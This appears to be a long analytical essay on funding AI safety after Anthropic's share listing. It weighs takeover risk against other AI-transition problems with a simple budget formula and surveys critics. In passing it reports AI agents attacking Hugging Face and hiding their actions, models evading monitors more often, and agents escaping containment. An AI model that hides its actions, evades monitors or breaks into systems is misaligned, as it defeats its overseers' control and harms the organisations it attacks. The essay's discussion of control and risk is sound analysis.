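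That choice follows from the estimates. Suppose the chance of takeover is 95%, and the other problems would ruin 20% of the futures without a takeover. The chance of a good outcome is then 0.05 × 0.8, or 4%. Solving all the other problems would raise it to 5%, while cutting the takeover risk by one percentage point would raise it to 4.8%. If the takeover risk is 20%, the chance of a good outcome is 64%. Solving all the other problems would then add 16 percentage points, while cutting the takeover risk by one point would still add only 0.8.

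Most funders don't hold such extreme views about takeover, so something else must explain why they neglect the other problems. Some of the neglect is due to timing, since 80,000 Hours moved power grabs up its list only in June 2025 and organisations take time to grow. But Coefficient's main AI portfolio grew by about $650 million in the following year, roughly 160 times Forethought's annual budget. Funders could have paid for everything the small fields were ready to do with a negligible share of their money.

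### A share listing and a great many promises

Much more money may be coming. Anthropic went public on 18 November 2026 at $83 a share, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion. Canelakes describes three separate sources of giving.

Anthropic has put 5% of its shares into an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, worth about $74 billion at the 23 November share price. About half of its employees take part in a donation programme, in which the company adds up to three shares for each one they pledge. At $95 a share, employees had pledged about $23 billion, which would add another $53 billion from the company. The seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, which Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, values at $112 billion.

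The founders' pledges are the least certain. Anthropic describes them in its filing with the US regulator as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not settled how much to give, when, or to whom. The value of the pledges is also uncertain. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, estimated it from the last private share price, and by that measure the same pledges gained about 40% in value in less than a month.

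Before the listing, Berger told Smith that AI wealth might add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, or four to five times what the Gates Foundation spends. He relied on an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, who expected about $370 billion in new charitable assets if both Anthropic and OpenAI listed. The annual figure also depends on donors spending 10% of those assets each year. If they spent 5%, the minimum that American law sets for most private foundations, the total would be under $20 billion. Employees can also put shares into donor-advised funds, which have no minimum payout. Pollard quotes the historian Benjamin Soskis, who finds that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

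Only part of any new giving will go to AI. According to DT Next, Ransohoff expects donors to concentrate on the AI transition and what comes after it. But Anthropic's first gifts after the listing plans became public included $500,000 shared among a food bank, a homeless charity, a winter shelter and a toy programme, part of a $50 million pledge to San Francisco Bay Area charities. Pollard found groups working on global poverty and animal welfare preparing for the same money. Berger said he had basically no idea how much would come through Coefficient, because the donors are individuals who will decide for themselves.

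### Can the fields absorb it?

The small fields need very little of this money. At Forethought's cost of about $320,000 per person, doubling a field of 40 people would take roughly $13 million a year. One thousandth of $40 billion would pay for 125 researchers for a year. If even a few donors become interested in digital minds or seizures of power, the main constraint on those fields will be a shortage of people who know how to use the money, rather than funding.

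Grantmakers are scarce as well. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimates that 30 to 60 people worldwide do this work for AI safety. If they direct $1 billion a year, each is responsible for $17 million to $33 million. At $4 billion, each would be responsible for $67 million to $133 million. Coefficient says staff time is already the main limit on how much good it can do.

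This shortage tends to favour alignment. Suppose a grantmaker can investigate 20 proposals a year. They could direct $10 million if each proposal were for $500,000, or $400 million if each were for $20 million. A field with large, proven organisations can use $20 million grants, but a new field can't, and a grantmaker who has to find a founder and help design the organisation will investigate fewer than 20 proposals. Coefficient approved the first $10 million for Tsimerman's institute 12 days after the first conversation. Tsimerman had a Fields Medal, mathematics' most famous prize, and a clear plan to recruit people from an existing profession. Few people who want to study the ownership of other star systems have comparable credentials or recruitment plans.

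Coefficient says it prioritises results over distributing money, and it has started Project Tailwind to find potential founders of ambitious AI safety organisations. A similar effort for the small fields might achieve a lot at little cost, because each has so few organisations that one good founder would make a noticeable difference.

An opinion article in Fortune (2026) argues that people in technology are wrong to think charities lack the talent and speed to use so much money, since America's 1.8 million nonprofits already handle about $600 billion a year. This is a good argument for food banks and job training but a weak one for fields with a few dozen people. Even simple programmes need preparation. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, found that it couldn't grow quickly until it had arranged a supply of cheap mobile phones, which recipients need to get the money.

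Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* also asks what the windfall means for democracy. Anyone who studies concentrated power should study that question too. If a few hundred newly rich people let a few dozen grantmakers decide which problems of the AI transition get attention, the work will depend on the judgement of a very small group, even if they mean well.

### What if AI companies crash?

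*Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) lists the questions that Chen, a co-founder of Manifund, wrote for a strategy meeting in October, with comments from about five people who know the field. The first question is how likely Anthropic, OpenAI and other leading laboratories are to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter reported an estimate of 10% from Claude, but would have guessed higher.

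An 80% fall would reduce the $144 billion in Anthropic's fund, employee pledges and matching shares to about $29 billion. It would also affect donors who seem independent of the new listing. Chen suspects that Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, two of the field's main funders for years, have much of their wealth tied up in AI. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) raises the same worry about outside scrutiny. Redwood was funded by a $36 million grant from Coefficient when it helped investigate the July attack by OpenAI's agents, and future grants for such work will increasingly come from people whose wealth rises and falls with the companies under investigation.

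Another commenter thought a crash might not matter much, because money would be worth less if AI slowed down. The argument is fairly strong for alignment, because if the most dangerous systems are further away, researchers have longer to spend whatever money is left.

Funding that depends on AI shares works badly for slow projects on other problems. A law school that trains space lawyers, or an institute that spends ten years on a treaty, does most good if AGI comes late. A crash in those shares would make late AGI more likely and also take away the projects' income. Donors can protect such projects by selling some shares early and paying several years of costs in advance. They could also do this while the fields are still small, since endowing ten people costs far less than endowing a hundred.

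### Spend now, or buy AI labour later?

Coefficient has decided to spend faster. It argues that organisations need time to hire and plan, so money received today is worth more than money received in two years. Early grants are also more valuable if donations are about to rise sharply, because there will then be plenty of money later and not enough organisations to use it. Cari Tuna, who funds Coefficient with her husband, Moskovitz, told Stanford PACS that the couple are nearing a rate of spending that would use up their whole fortune rather than preserve it.

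In Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026), a podcast episode from October, MacAskill and Taylor make a case for donors saving some money to buy AI labour during the intelligence explosion. AI systems could then research problems beyond takeover, perhaps far more cheaply than people can today.

Whether a donor gains by waiting depends on how much research everyone else buys. Suppose $320,000 pays for one researcher today in a field of 40. With logarithmic returns, this adds about 0.025*w*, where *w* is the weight of the problem. Suppose also that in a few years the same money buys AI labour equal to 100 researchers. If everyone else has also multiplied their effort by 100, the donor adds 100 to a field of 4,000, which is again worth about 0.025*w*, so the donor has gained nothing by waiting.

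If the others have increased their effort only tenfold, the donor adds 100 to a field of 400. This is worth about 0.22*w*, nine times as much as hiring someone now. Waiting is then better if there is more than an 11% chance that the money still exists, someone will sell the labour, and the answer comes in time to be useful.

AI companies will use enormous amounts of AI labour to make their own systems work, and this will include much of alignment, so a donor who waits may find that field crowded. Nobody has a similar commercial reason to work out what people owe to digital minds or how to divide the galaxies fairly. Saving money to spend later therefore looks most attractive for neglected problems with late deadlines. It looks much worse for coups, which may become a danger before AI labour is cheap, and for building fields, because AI can't shorten the years that people such as lawyers need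 to gain experience.

A donor who saves money to spend on AI research later may also lose access to the best models. Some staff at Anthropic and OpenAI want to keep the strongest future models for internal use. If that happens, even a fund with billions of dollars could not buy work from those models. One remedy would be to ask the companies now, while they are still seeking public approval, to reserve part of their computing power for research on these problems. This would also protect the work from a fall in a company's share price.

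MacAskill and Taylor also think wealthy donors should consider letting others direct much of their giving. That would suit donors who have no time to learn about a dozen unfamiliar problems, though the few dozen people who already have too much to do would then have more money to allocate.

Contracts partly determine when the newest donors can give. Many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and the founders may have to wait until November 2027 for some of theirs. Legg thinks minimal AGI will probably exist by about then. If he is right, many of these donors will make their first large gifts when AI can already do much of the research they want to pay for.

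## What split of effort has been proposed, and how could one calculate it?

Few people have proposed a numerical split of effort, and their figures are shares of different things. MacAskill's are the most detailed. In October 2025 he suggested that perhaps 15% of people in effective altruism should work mainly on problems outside the movement's classic causes, rising to 30% or more over time. The classic causes include AI safety, global health, factory farming, engineered pandemics and building up the movement itself. He wanted at least half of the movement to keep in mind that they might move into the newer causes within a few years.

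He also proposed that at least 30% of the material in the movement's courses cover the newer causes, and that about half of its online debate concern the transition to a world with AGI. He set the figure for debate higher because he thinks these ideas are fresher and attract more interest.

None of these figures is a share of the AI safety field. Suppose 15% of people in effective altruism work on the newer causes. They would make up a third of the two groups combined if another 30% worked on AI safety, and 23% if another 50% did (both AI safety percentages are invented). Worldwide the share would be smaller still, because many alignment researchers have no connection with effective altruism. MacAskill thinks the newer causes together matter at least as much as alignment and pandemics, so his 15% seems to reflect how many people these fields can use now.

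### Other numbers, high and low

In July 2024, users of the EA Forum debated whether AI welfare should be an EA priority. *Announcing AI Welfare Debate Week (July 1-7)* (2024) defined this as giving it 5% of the talent and 5% of the money that people were free to direct to any cause. One reader took the money share to mean about $10 million by the end of 2025, while a commenter on *Making AI welfare an EA priority requires justifications* put it at $50 million a year. The second commenter considered AI welfare important but thought the field lacked the trained people and a clear enough strategy to use that much, and that the money could easily make things worse.

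80,000 Hours once had a list of five top problems and a second list of ten that it considered similarly pressing but less developed. It said it would be equally excited to see some readers, "say, 10-20%", work on the second list, according to a forum post read out on the podcast The Nonlinear Library. It has stopped scoring problems numerically. Arden Koehler, then responsible for the ranking, explained in a reply to *Should 80,000 Hours be more transparent about how they rank* that the calculations had not really driven the organisation's views and made them look more precise than they were.

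At the low end, Dickens recommended no projects on digital minds, coups or moral error, because he saw no way to solve those problems in time. The grantmaker who considers takeover nearly certain gives the other problems nothing.

Some specialists have said which way the split should move without saying how far. In February 2026, 59 people at a meeting of leaders in AI safety and existential risk rated several areas from −2 (much less effort) to +2 (much more). Human takeovers using AI averaged +0.78, better futures +0.51 and takeover by misaligned AI −0.14. The negative score came almost entirely from people with longer timelines. One critic objected that the organisers had invited people with similar views and recommended memos that argued for work on human takeovers, though the organisers doubted that the memos had much influence. The question was also unclear about whether more effort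 for one area had to come from another.

### Dividing a fixed budget

A calculation can at least show what someone has to believe for a given split to be right. This one is only illustrative. It assumes that alignment work affects only *S*, the chance of surviving, and other work affects only *F*, the value of the future if we survive, with *V* = *S* × *F* as before. Suppose 1% more alignment effort raises *S* by α%, and 1% more effort on other problems raises *F* by β%.

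Let alignment get a fraction *s* of the budget and the other problems 1 − *s*. If α and β are constant, *S* is proportional to *s*^α and *F* to (1 − *s*)^β, so

ln *V* = α ln *s* + β ln(1 − *s*) + a constant.

At the best split, moving a little money in either direction makes no difference to *V*. Setting the derivative to zero gives α/*s* = β/(1 − *s*), and therefore

*s* = α/(α + β).

*When causes multiply*, a post on the EA Forum, derives the same rule for any two causes whose effects multiply, using a formula that economists first applied to labour and capital. When α/*s* = β/(1 − *s*), the last dollar spent on each cause does the same amount of good. Oehlsen (2024) describes how Open Philanthropy applied this principle to its grants for global health and wellbeing.

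The earlier model of alignment's difficulty gave four values for α. The table shows alignment's share of the budget for each of them at three invented values of β.

| State of alignment | α | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly solved | 0.03 | 75% | 23% | 6% |
| In the balance | 0.15 | 94% | 60% | 23% |
| Hard but responsive | 0.27 | 96% | 73% | 35% |
| Hopeless | 0.018 | 64% | 15% | 3% |

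The right split depends only on the ratio of α to β. If α is nine times β, the right share for alignment is 90%, whatever the size of the budget.

These shares use today's α, but the formula should use the value α would have at the best split. Suppose alignment now gets 90% of the combined effort, which fits the headcounts if alignment has 1,000 people and the smaller fields have about 110 in total. When alignment is nearly solved, using today's α of 0.03 in the formula would cut alignment's share to 23%. But that cut would lower *S* from 90% to about 86% and raise α to 0.043, which implies a larger share. Repeating the calculation until the share and α agree gives about 29%. When the outcome could go either way, the same correction only moves alignment's share from 60% to 61%.

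β changes too. Open Philanthropy tended to treat returns to grantmaking as logarithmic by default, as *Pareto-distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* reports, and with logarithmic returns β falls as *F* rises. If *F* and β both start at 0.1, a sevenfold increase in other work would lower β to about 0.08.

### Which inputs move the answer most?

Nobody has measured β. The closest published figures are for solvability, which 80,000 Hours defines as the share of a problem that people would solve by doubling the resources devoted to it. 80,000 Hours suggests 10% to 100% for a problem where progress is easy and perhaps 1% where progress is slow.

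We can turn these figures into values of β. If *F* is 0.1, the unsolved part of the problem is 0.9. If doubling the effort solves 1% of that part, *F* rises by 9% to 0.109, and β is about 0.12. If doubling the effort solves 10% of it, *F* rises to 0.19, and β is about 0.93. With α at 0.15, alignment's share is 55% in the first case and 14% in the second.

The result also depends on how good we expect surviving futures to be. Someone who puts *F* at 0.5 and agrees that doubling the effort would solve 1% of the problem expects that doubling to raise *F* by only 1%. That makes β about 0.014 and alignment's share 91%. Two people who agree on how hard the work is could therefore recommend shares for alignment as different as 55% and 91%.

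β varies more than 60-fold in these examples, while α varies 15-fold across the table. If these ranges are roughly right, better evidence about what other work can achieve would help determine the split more than better evidence about alignment would.

A rough answer may be good enough. With α at 0.15 and β at 0.1, the best share for alignment is 60%, but a share of 50% or 70% lowers *V* by only about half a percent. A share of 90% lowers it by 7.5%. The loss grows quickly only when one kind of work gets very little effort. The formula exaggerates that loss, because it makes *F* zero if nobody in the field works on other problems. Courts, scientists and later AI systems would still do some of that work.

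### What the formula leaves out

Many projects raise both *S* and *F*. We can extend the formula to cover them by giving each kind of work a weight, which is the percentage by which 1% more of that work raises *V*. We then divide the budget in proportion to the weights. If 1% more work on detecting secret loyalties raised *S* and *F* by 0.06% each, its weight would be 0.12. It should then get more money than a kind of work for which 1% more effort raised *F* alone by 0.1%.

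Damage counts in the same way. If 1% more work on other problems raises *F* by 0.1% but lowers *S* by 0.04%, that work's weight is 0.1 − 0.04 = 0.06, and alignment's share rises from 60% to 71%. Work against takeover can also do damage. Dickens thinks warnings about superintelligence have led some people to start AI companies so that they could build it first.

The formula also assumes that people can change fields immediately. With 1,110 people in total, cutting alignment's share from 90% to 60% means the other fields would have to grow from 110 people to about 440. If they doubled every three years, as technical safety did between 2022 and 2025, this would take six years, and several forecasters expect AGI sooner.

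The biggest omission may be work to slow or halt AI development. Suppose alignment is hopeless, with an α of 0.018, while work on other problems and work on slowing AI each have a weight of 0.1. Alignment then gets 8% of the budget, and the other two get 46% each. Dickens also prefers the option of slowing down.

MacAskill also favours slowing the intelligence explosion, but he expects the first few months to matter most. He thinks stretching it from six months to a year would do at least as much good as stretching it from ten years to twenty, and would be far easier. A reader replied that this may not hold if several problems must all be solved. Suppose there are four problems, each with a 50% chance of being solved without a pause, and each decade of pause halves the chance of failing at any one of them. For a single problem, the first decade adds 25 percentage points to the chance of success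 and the second adds 12.5. But the chance of solving all four rises from 6% to 32% in the first decade and to 59% in the second, so the second decade adds slightly more. MacAskill's view fits better if solving some of the problems is worth a lot even when others remain.

### Why one person should not copy the field's split

A field can give 60% of its effort to alignment, but most people can do only one job well. 80,000 Hours suggests imagining the ideal allocation for the whole world, then choosing a problem that is far below its ideal share and that suits you. That choice depends on how the field's effort is currently divided. If α is 0.15, β is 0.1 and 90% of the effort is in alignment, the next person's value is proportional to 0.15/0.9 ≈ 0.17 in alignment and 0.1/0.1 = 1 elsewhere. The next person would do six times as much good on the other problems, even though alignment should have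 the larger share overall.

That sixfold advantage applies to someone equally good at both. 80,000 Hours thinks a better fit can make a person 100 times as effective, so a talented alignment researcher who would be a mediocre lawyer should stay in alignment. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) likewise predicts that fit will decide many careers, because the ideal mix includes plenty of both kinds of work. 80,000 Hours thinks power concentration is probably the best option for people well placed to work on it.

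People also have to consider what others will do. In this example, the advantage of the smaller fields disappears once about 330 alignment researchers have moved. If 500 moved at once, alignment would be left with 45% of the effort, and the next person would do nearly twice as much good in alignment as in the smaller fields. 80,000 Hours accepts that its list would have to be totally different if everyone followed it.

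The first few people to enter a field also produce information for everyone else. 80,000 Hours said in 2025 that further study might show AI-enabled power grabs to be less pressing than they seemed, or to add little risk if people dealt with the other dangers. A large group can spare a few people to find out, even if most of them would individually do more good elsewhere.

A small donor is in much the same position as one person. *When causes multiply* acknowledges that a group too small to change the world's split will often do best by choosing one cause. At Forethought's cost per person, $10 million would pay for about 31 researchers for a year. Adding them all to the smaller fields would reduce the advantage there from a factor of six to just under five, so the donor has no reason to divide the money.

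Coefficient can't reason this way, because it provides most of the philanthropic money for AI safety, and its own split largely determines the field's. Its choices also affect what smaller donors should do. In 2025, Forethought said private money was especially valuable for work on better futures because Coefficient would not want to fund many of the areas. If Coefficient started to fund them heavily, a small donor might do more good by returning to alignment.

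## Why do informed people disagree?

MacAskill wants many more people to work on digital minds and seizures of power, while Dickens recommends no projects on either. Some of this disagreement is about facts, such as how quickly AI will change the world, and some is about values, such as how much distant generations matter. People also disagree about what counts as a good reason to put one problem ahead of another. Karnofsky and MacAskill worry about many of the same problems, but Karnofsky wants to be fairly confident that work on a problem will help before ranking it above preventing takeover, while MacAskill is more willing to act on rough estimates.

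Other people reject the terms of the debate. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread through society slowly, as electricity did (*AI as Normal Technology*, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They revised this view after this year's attacks by AI agents (Kapoor and Narayanan, *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, 2026). AlgorithmWatch, which studies the effects of automated systems on people's rights, wants governments to concentrate on existing models (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives*, 2025). The philosopher Alice Crary (2026) objects that effective altruism's method borrows from standard economics the assumption that the economy is separate from ethics and ecology.

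In the table, a dash means that the works discussed here take no clear position.

| | Takeover risk | Takeoff speed | Can other problems wait for better AI? | Weight on the far future | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill | About 20% in his main example, including other catastrophes | Could bring a century of progress in a decade | Some can, but seizures of power can't | Very high | The newer problems, alongside takeover |
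| Karnofsky | Serious, but no figure | – | Hard to know today what would help | – | Preventing takeover |
| Hadshar and co-authors | – | 100 times the research capacity on AI strategy in about five years | Most questions about later stages can | – | Questions that arise early |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Extinction, if anyone builds superintelligence with today's methods | Progress won't stop at the human level | – | – | Stopping development |
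| Dickens | – | – | Philosophical ones probably can't without a pause | – | A pause |
| Kapoor and Narayanan | Control can keep up if people invest in it | Slow, because institutions adapt slowly | Specific dangers need defences now | They study the medium term | Control and resilience |
| Loi and colleagues | They take long-term risks seriously | – | Existing models need governing now | They reject "longtermist abstractions" | Governing today's systems |

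MacAskill is the only person in the table whose case depends heavily on the far future. Yudkowsky and Soares expect superintelligence to kill people alive today, so someone who doesn't care about the far future could still agree with them. Disagreement about how much future generations matter therefore explains more of the dispute about flourishing than of the dispute about takeover.

### Is AI a normal technology?

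Narayanan and Kapoor think AI is important, and Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, compares its scale to that of the industrial revolution. But they argue that a technology changes society only after people have turned it into products, learned new skills and reorganised their work, which usually takes far longer than inventing it. In a podcast interview described in the Berkman Klein Center's *Meta on Trial + Is A.I. a 'Normal' Technology?* (2025), Narayanan said that an AI's power depends partly on where people deploy it, which people can control. He and Kapoor therefore favour resilience and defences against specific dangers over planning for an intelligence explosion.

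Evidence from software engineering partly supports them. In a September 2026 note, Narayanan observed that AI writes nearly all the code at many companies, yet they still need engineers and release software only moderately faster. Kwa similarly estimates that researchers' productivity at Anthropic rose far less than their output of code. Narayanan expects the same in most office jobs, because people will still have to do the work that is hard to specify as a task.

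The events of 2026 led Kapoor and Narayanan to change some of their views. They admit that they paid too little attention to dangers during development and testing, trusted companies too much to take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking. But they think the attack on the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents supports their claim that AI becomes dangerous gradually. The agents hid their actions poorly, and the public learned of the attack while such systems were still far from causing serious harm. The next such incident may not be discovered as early, since AISI found that recent models evade monitors more often.

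The two also say that known methods of control, which limit what an AI can do whatever its aims are, would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. They conclude that extra investment will probably achieve more in control than in alignment, and they want AI companies to be liable for what their agents do. 80,000 Hours counts alignment and control together, so a donor could favor control without changing the split between takeover and the other problems.

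Narayanan also seems to have changed his mind about AI that improves itself. In 2025, O'Reilly, a technology publisher, quoted him as saying that its arrival would follow the usual slow pattern. By July 2026 he defended the framework "unless and until" something like self-improvement broke the pattern. In September he wrote that a fully closed loop, in which AI improves itself without human oversight, could upset the balance between people and AI, and that regulators should target it rather than computing power. He doubts that such a loop would lead to superintelligence, because the main bottlenecks are outside the laboratory. But he and MacAskill now worry about the same event, even if they disagree about how near it is and what would follow.

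The best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that some dangers don't require AI to spread widely. A coup requires only one army to adopt it. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves say that agents can carry out cyberattacks autonomously. *AI is not normal technology*, a post on LessWrong, adds that AI's effects could arrive gradually without resembling those of earlier technologies. It argues that Narayanan and Kapoor's policies may be right because AI is not normal, which would make it especially dangerous to slow down defences while attackers speed up.

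Dan Williams, who broadly sympathises with the sceptics, thinks their best arguments show only that AI will change the world more slowly and less completely than others expect. He also notes that many sceptics have forecast badly. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so in July 2025. This is evidence about what AI can do rather than how quickly a ministry or hospital will use it, so it barely weakens Narayanan's main claim. But Williams is right that sceptics must allow for being wrong. In the earlier example of an agreement that people can revise, someone who thinks there is only a 5% chance of a short warning should still support starting early if it costs less than 3 units.

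### Do both camps neglect people harmed now?

Another group of critics says that alignment researchers and people preparing for an intelligence explosion both neglect the people AI already affects, such as a family that loses its benefits because of a faulty algorithm. Loi and colleagues object that superintelligence gets outsized attention while highly capable models already need urgent governance, though they don't dismiss long-term risks. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, blames the language of both doom and utopia for misdirecting public concern, and counts at least one episode a year since 2023 in which fears about safety dominated the debate. Some of these critics don't side with Narayanan and Kapoor either. For example, Watters (2026) rejects their label in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk about AI in education.

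Greenwood (2026), in *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, imagines a country that left drones almost unregulated and, instead of paying aviation engineers to study collisions with airliners, paid bloggers to think about superintelligent dogs that grow thumbs and fly drones into people. The analogy is unfair to research on AI takeover because AI agents did break into other companies' computers this year, while the dog scenario is purely imaginary. It is fairer about expertise. Kapoor and Narayanan report that cybersecurity practitioners mostly blamed the attacks on a failure to take basic precautions, the sort of mistake an experienced safety engineer might have caught.

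Work on future AI risks can be faulted for neglecting people harmed by AI now only if it takes something from them. It probably takes little money, since many effective altruists who stopped funding AI safety would probably give to global health or animal welfare rather than to victims of faulty algorithms. It more plausibly competes for political attention, though a law making companies liable for their AI agents could help present victims and discourage reckless development.

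Someone can also believe that people alive today should take priority. They would still have to estimate how likely an AI takeover is in the next ten years, because a takeover would harm those people too.

The line between present and future harm is also becoming less clear. Even Émile Torres, a fierce critic of effective altruism, warns of a potentially catastrophic wave of AI-assisted hacking in *Could AI-Assisted Hackers Shut Down the Internet?* (2026). In October, attackers who may have used AI agents set refrigerators in French supermarkets to defrost, spoiling millions of dollars' worth of food. Better defences against such attacks would help shopkeepers now and might also hinder a misaligned AI later.

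### Does preparation make a halt less likely?

Advocates of a halt think that preparing for an intelligence explosion means accepting something people should prevent. *Which side of the AI safety community are you in*, a post on the EA Forum, contrasts a Camp A, which tends to accept voluntary commitments by companies, with a Camp B, which wants binding standards like those for medicines. Under Camp B's standards, companies could still sell powerful tools that people can control, but nobody could build superintelligence until it met agreed safety requirements. From this point of view, negotiating how the US and China should share the gains from superintelligence looks like planning for someone to build it without meeting those requirements.

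Companies' own preparations also look unreliable. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026), published by the campaign group ControlAI, cites a report that OpenAI disbanded the team that judges whether its models are too dangerous. OpenAI had just said it could no longer rule out that one of its models had reached the most dangerous level of hacking ability.

Opponents of nuclear weapons made a similar argument about civil defence in the 1980s, saying that planning shelters made nuclear war look survivable and so made it more likely. The strength of this objection to preparing for an intelligence explosion depends on how much preparation helps and how much it reduces the chance of a halt. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the future is worth 1 after a halt, 0.4 after an explosion that people have prepared for, and 0.3 after one they haven't. If a halt has a 20% chance,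 preparation does more good than harm unless it cuts that chance to below about 7%. But if preparation raises the value of a future with an explosion only from 0.30 to 0.31, it does more harm than good if it lowers the chance of a halt by more than about 1.2 percentage points. Someone who expects superintelligence to kill everyone however well people prepare will therefore find the objection much more convincing than MacAskill does.

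The best reply is that a halt requires much of the same work. To enforce one, governments would have to inspect data centres and settle what each country must disclose. They would also need to decide who can end it. Camp B's comparison with medicines leaves out some of this work, because drug regulators check whether a drug is safe for patients and don't have to consider whether a president could use it to seize power. The objection is stronger against work that is useful only after an intelligence explosion, such as rules for dividing the galaxies. Anyone who thinks a halt is achievable has good reason to leave that work until later.

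### Should humanists take over?

In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Connor Williams (2026) argues that the movement is too close to AI companies and too open to handing the future to AI, and that humanists should take the lead instead. Dan Hendrycks, also writing in AI Frontiers, warns that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction to fill the universe with blissful AIs.

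The field does have ties to industry. Karnofsky and Carlsmith both worked at its largest funder before they helped write Anthropic's constitution. Carlsmith showed his post about moving to Anthropic to both organisations' communications staff before publishing it, though he was speaking only for himself. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, notes that Anthropic's share listing has made many staff who sympathise with effective altruism very rich. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, fears the billions in donations that will follow, and points to the movement's support for Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire now in prison. All this is a good reason to want outside checks on donors, but it isn't evidence about whether AI takeover is likely.

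Effective altruism as a whole also does not clearly serve the AI industry. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, reports that the Trump administration attacks the movement for spreading "doom", which is nearly the opposite of the complaint that it serves the industry. Each complaint could be true of different people, since effective altruists include staff at AI companies and people who want to stop those companies.

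From spring 2027, Anthropic's employees will be able to give away most of their shares, and their donations will be a better test of Williams's charge. The charge will look much stronger if groups that campaign for a halt or strict limits then lose funding while groups that work with the companies gain it, and weaker if donors fund proposals that would lower the value of their own shares.

The charge of wanting to hand the future to AI is harder to test, because it mixes a prediction with a value judgment. MacAskill wants to slow the intelligence explosion and keep choices open, which seems to count against the charge. But he also takes seriously the possibility that digital minds have interests that matter morally. A humanist who thinks people should stay in charge whatever those minds are like has a moral disagreement with him that no election result or experiment would resolve.

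### What else shapes people's opinions?

People's opinions also vary with where they work. MacAskill reports in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* that he heard effective altruism described as a fading "legacy movement" largely by people heavily involved in AI safety, for instance at Constellation, a shared office in Berkeley. *The soul of EA is in trouble* describes a "tidal wave" of former effective altruists who now identify only as people working on AI safety. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Noah Smith (2026) says that nearly every discussion of AI safety he hears in San Francisco centres on an intelligence explosion, and he doubts that this is the right focus. Working in these places may change people's opinions, but the places also attract people who already think alike. To separate the two effects, someone would have to survey newcomers before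 they arrive and again a year later.

Professional training also matters. Kapoor and Narayanan write that the AI safety community mostly interpreted this year's attacks as a crisis for alignment, while security practitioners saw poor security. Each group saw the kind of problem it knows how to solve. The same probably happens with the grand challenges. MacAskill is a philosopher, and many of the problems he wants people to take up need philosophers. Narayanan studies how AI agents perform in real use, where he thinks the important limits are. This doesn't make them wrong, since people also choose careers that suit what they already believe.

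Some problems are also easier to picture. Since July, people who worry about AI agents escaping control can point to a real attack. There is no known example yet of a coup carried out with AI, and a digital mind that suffered might look exactly like one that didn't. Present harms have identifiable victims, which helps critics like AlgorithmWatch, but being easier to imagine doesn't make a problem more important.

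Money and reputation affect every side. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) charges that the movement's money increasingly goes to its own members. That is a real danger because a few dozen grantmakers choose among people they often know, and researchers who doubt the field's value are unlikely to apply. Forethought, for its part, raises money by arguing that problems other than alignment deserve more funding.

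Critics have incentives as well. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) say their essay quickly became the most influential thing either had done. They renamed their newsletter after it and began turning it into a book, so they now have more to lose by abandoning the idea. To their credit, they have still published a list of their mistakes. Torres's attack on effective altruism includes an appeal for 97 more paying subscribers to cover the year's bills, and readers who pay for such attacks may not want to hear that the movement is right about something.

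AI companies have the largest financial stake. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund's meeting in October that the world should expect rapid change from AI. In *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026), he acknowledges that he both narrates what is happening in AI and helps cause it. This disclosure helps, but it doesn't remove the conflict of interest. People can't judge how much the conflict matters without first judging the facts. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) observes that the company looks great to someone who thinks its approach can solve the problems, but that things look grim for everyone if the problems are much harder than that.

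Secrecy may have made these effects worse. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, the field's founders worked quietly because they feared that publicity would start a race to build superintelligence. The fear was reasonable, since Nick Bostrom's book warning about superintelligence partly motivated the founding of OpenAI. But researchers who avoid attention also hear less from outsiders who might notice their blind spots.

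Someone's stake in a question can explain why they believe something without showing that the belief is false. It is mainly a reason to give more weight to statements that go against the speaker's interests, and to ask people to say in advance what would change their minds.

### Which disagreements could evidence settle?

Evidence could help resolve many of the factual disputes. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss Narayanan's idea that an AI agent must fail under real conditions before it can learn to do a job well, which takes time and requires people willing to tolerate the failures. His idea would be much less plausible if agents trained entirely in simulation worked reliably for real customers. If companies kept finding that each new use needed years of trial and error, that would count against MacAskill and Moorhouse's view.

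Evidence helps only if people accept it when it comes. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago many computer scientists, himself included, said they would start to worry once AI agents escaped containment, conspired to hack websites and solved major problems in mathematics. All of this has now happened, and he complains that some sceptics have picked a new sign to wait for. People who expect disaster can likewise pick a later date each time the predicted one passes without it.

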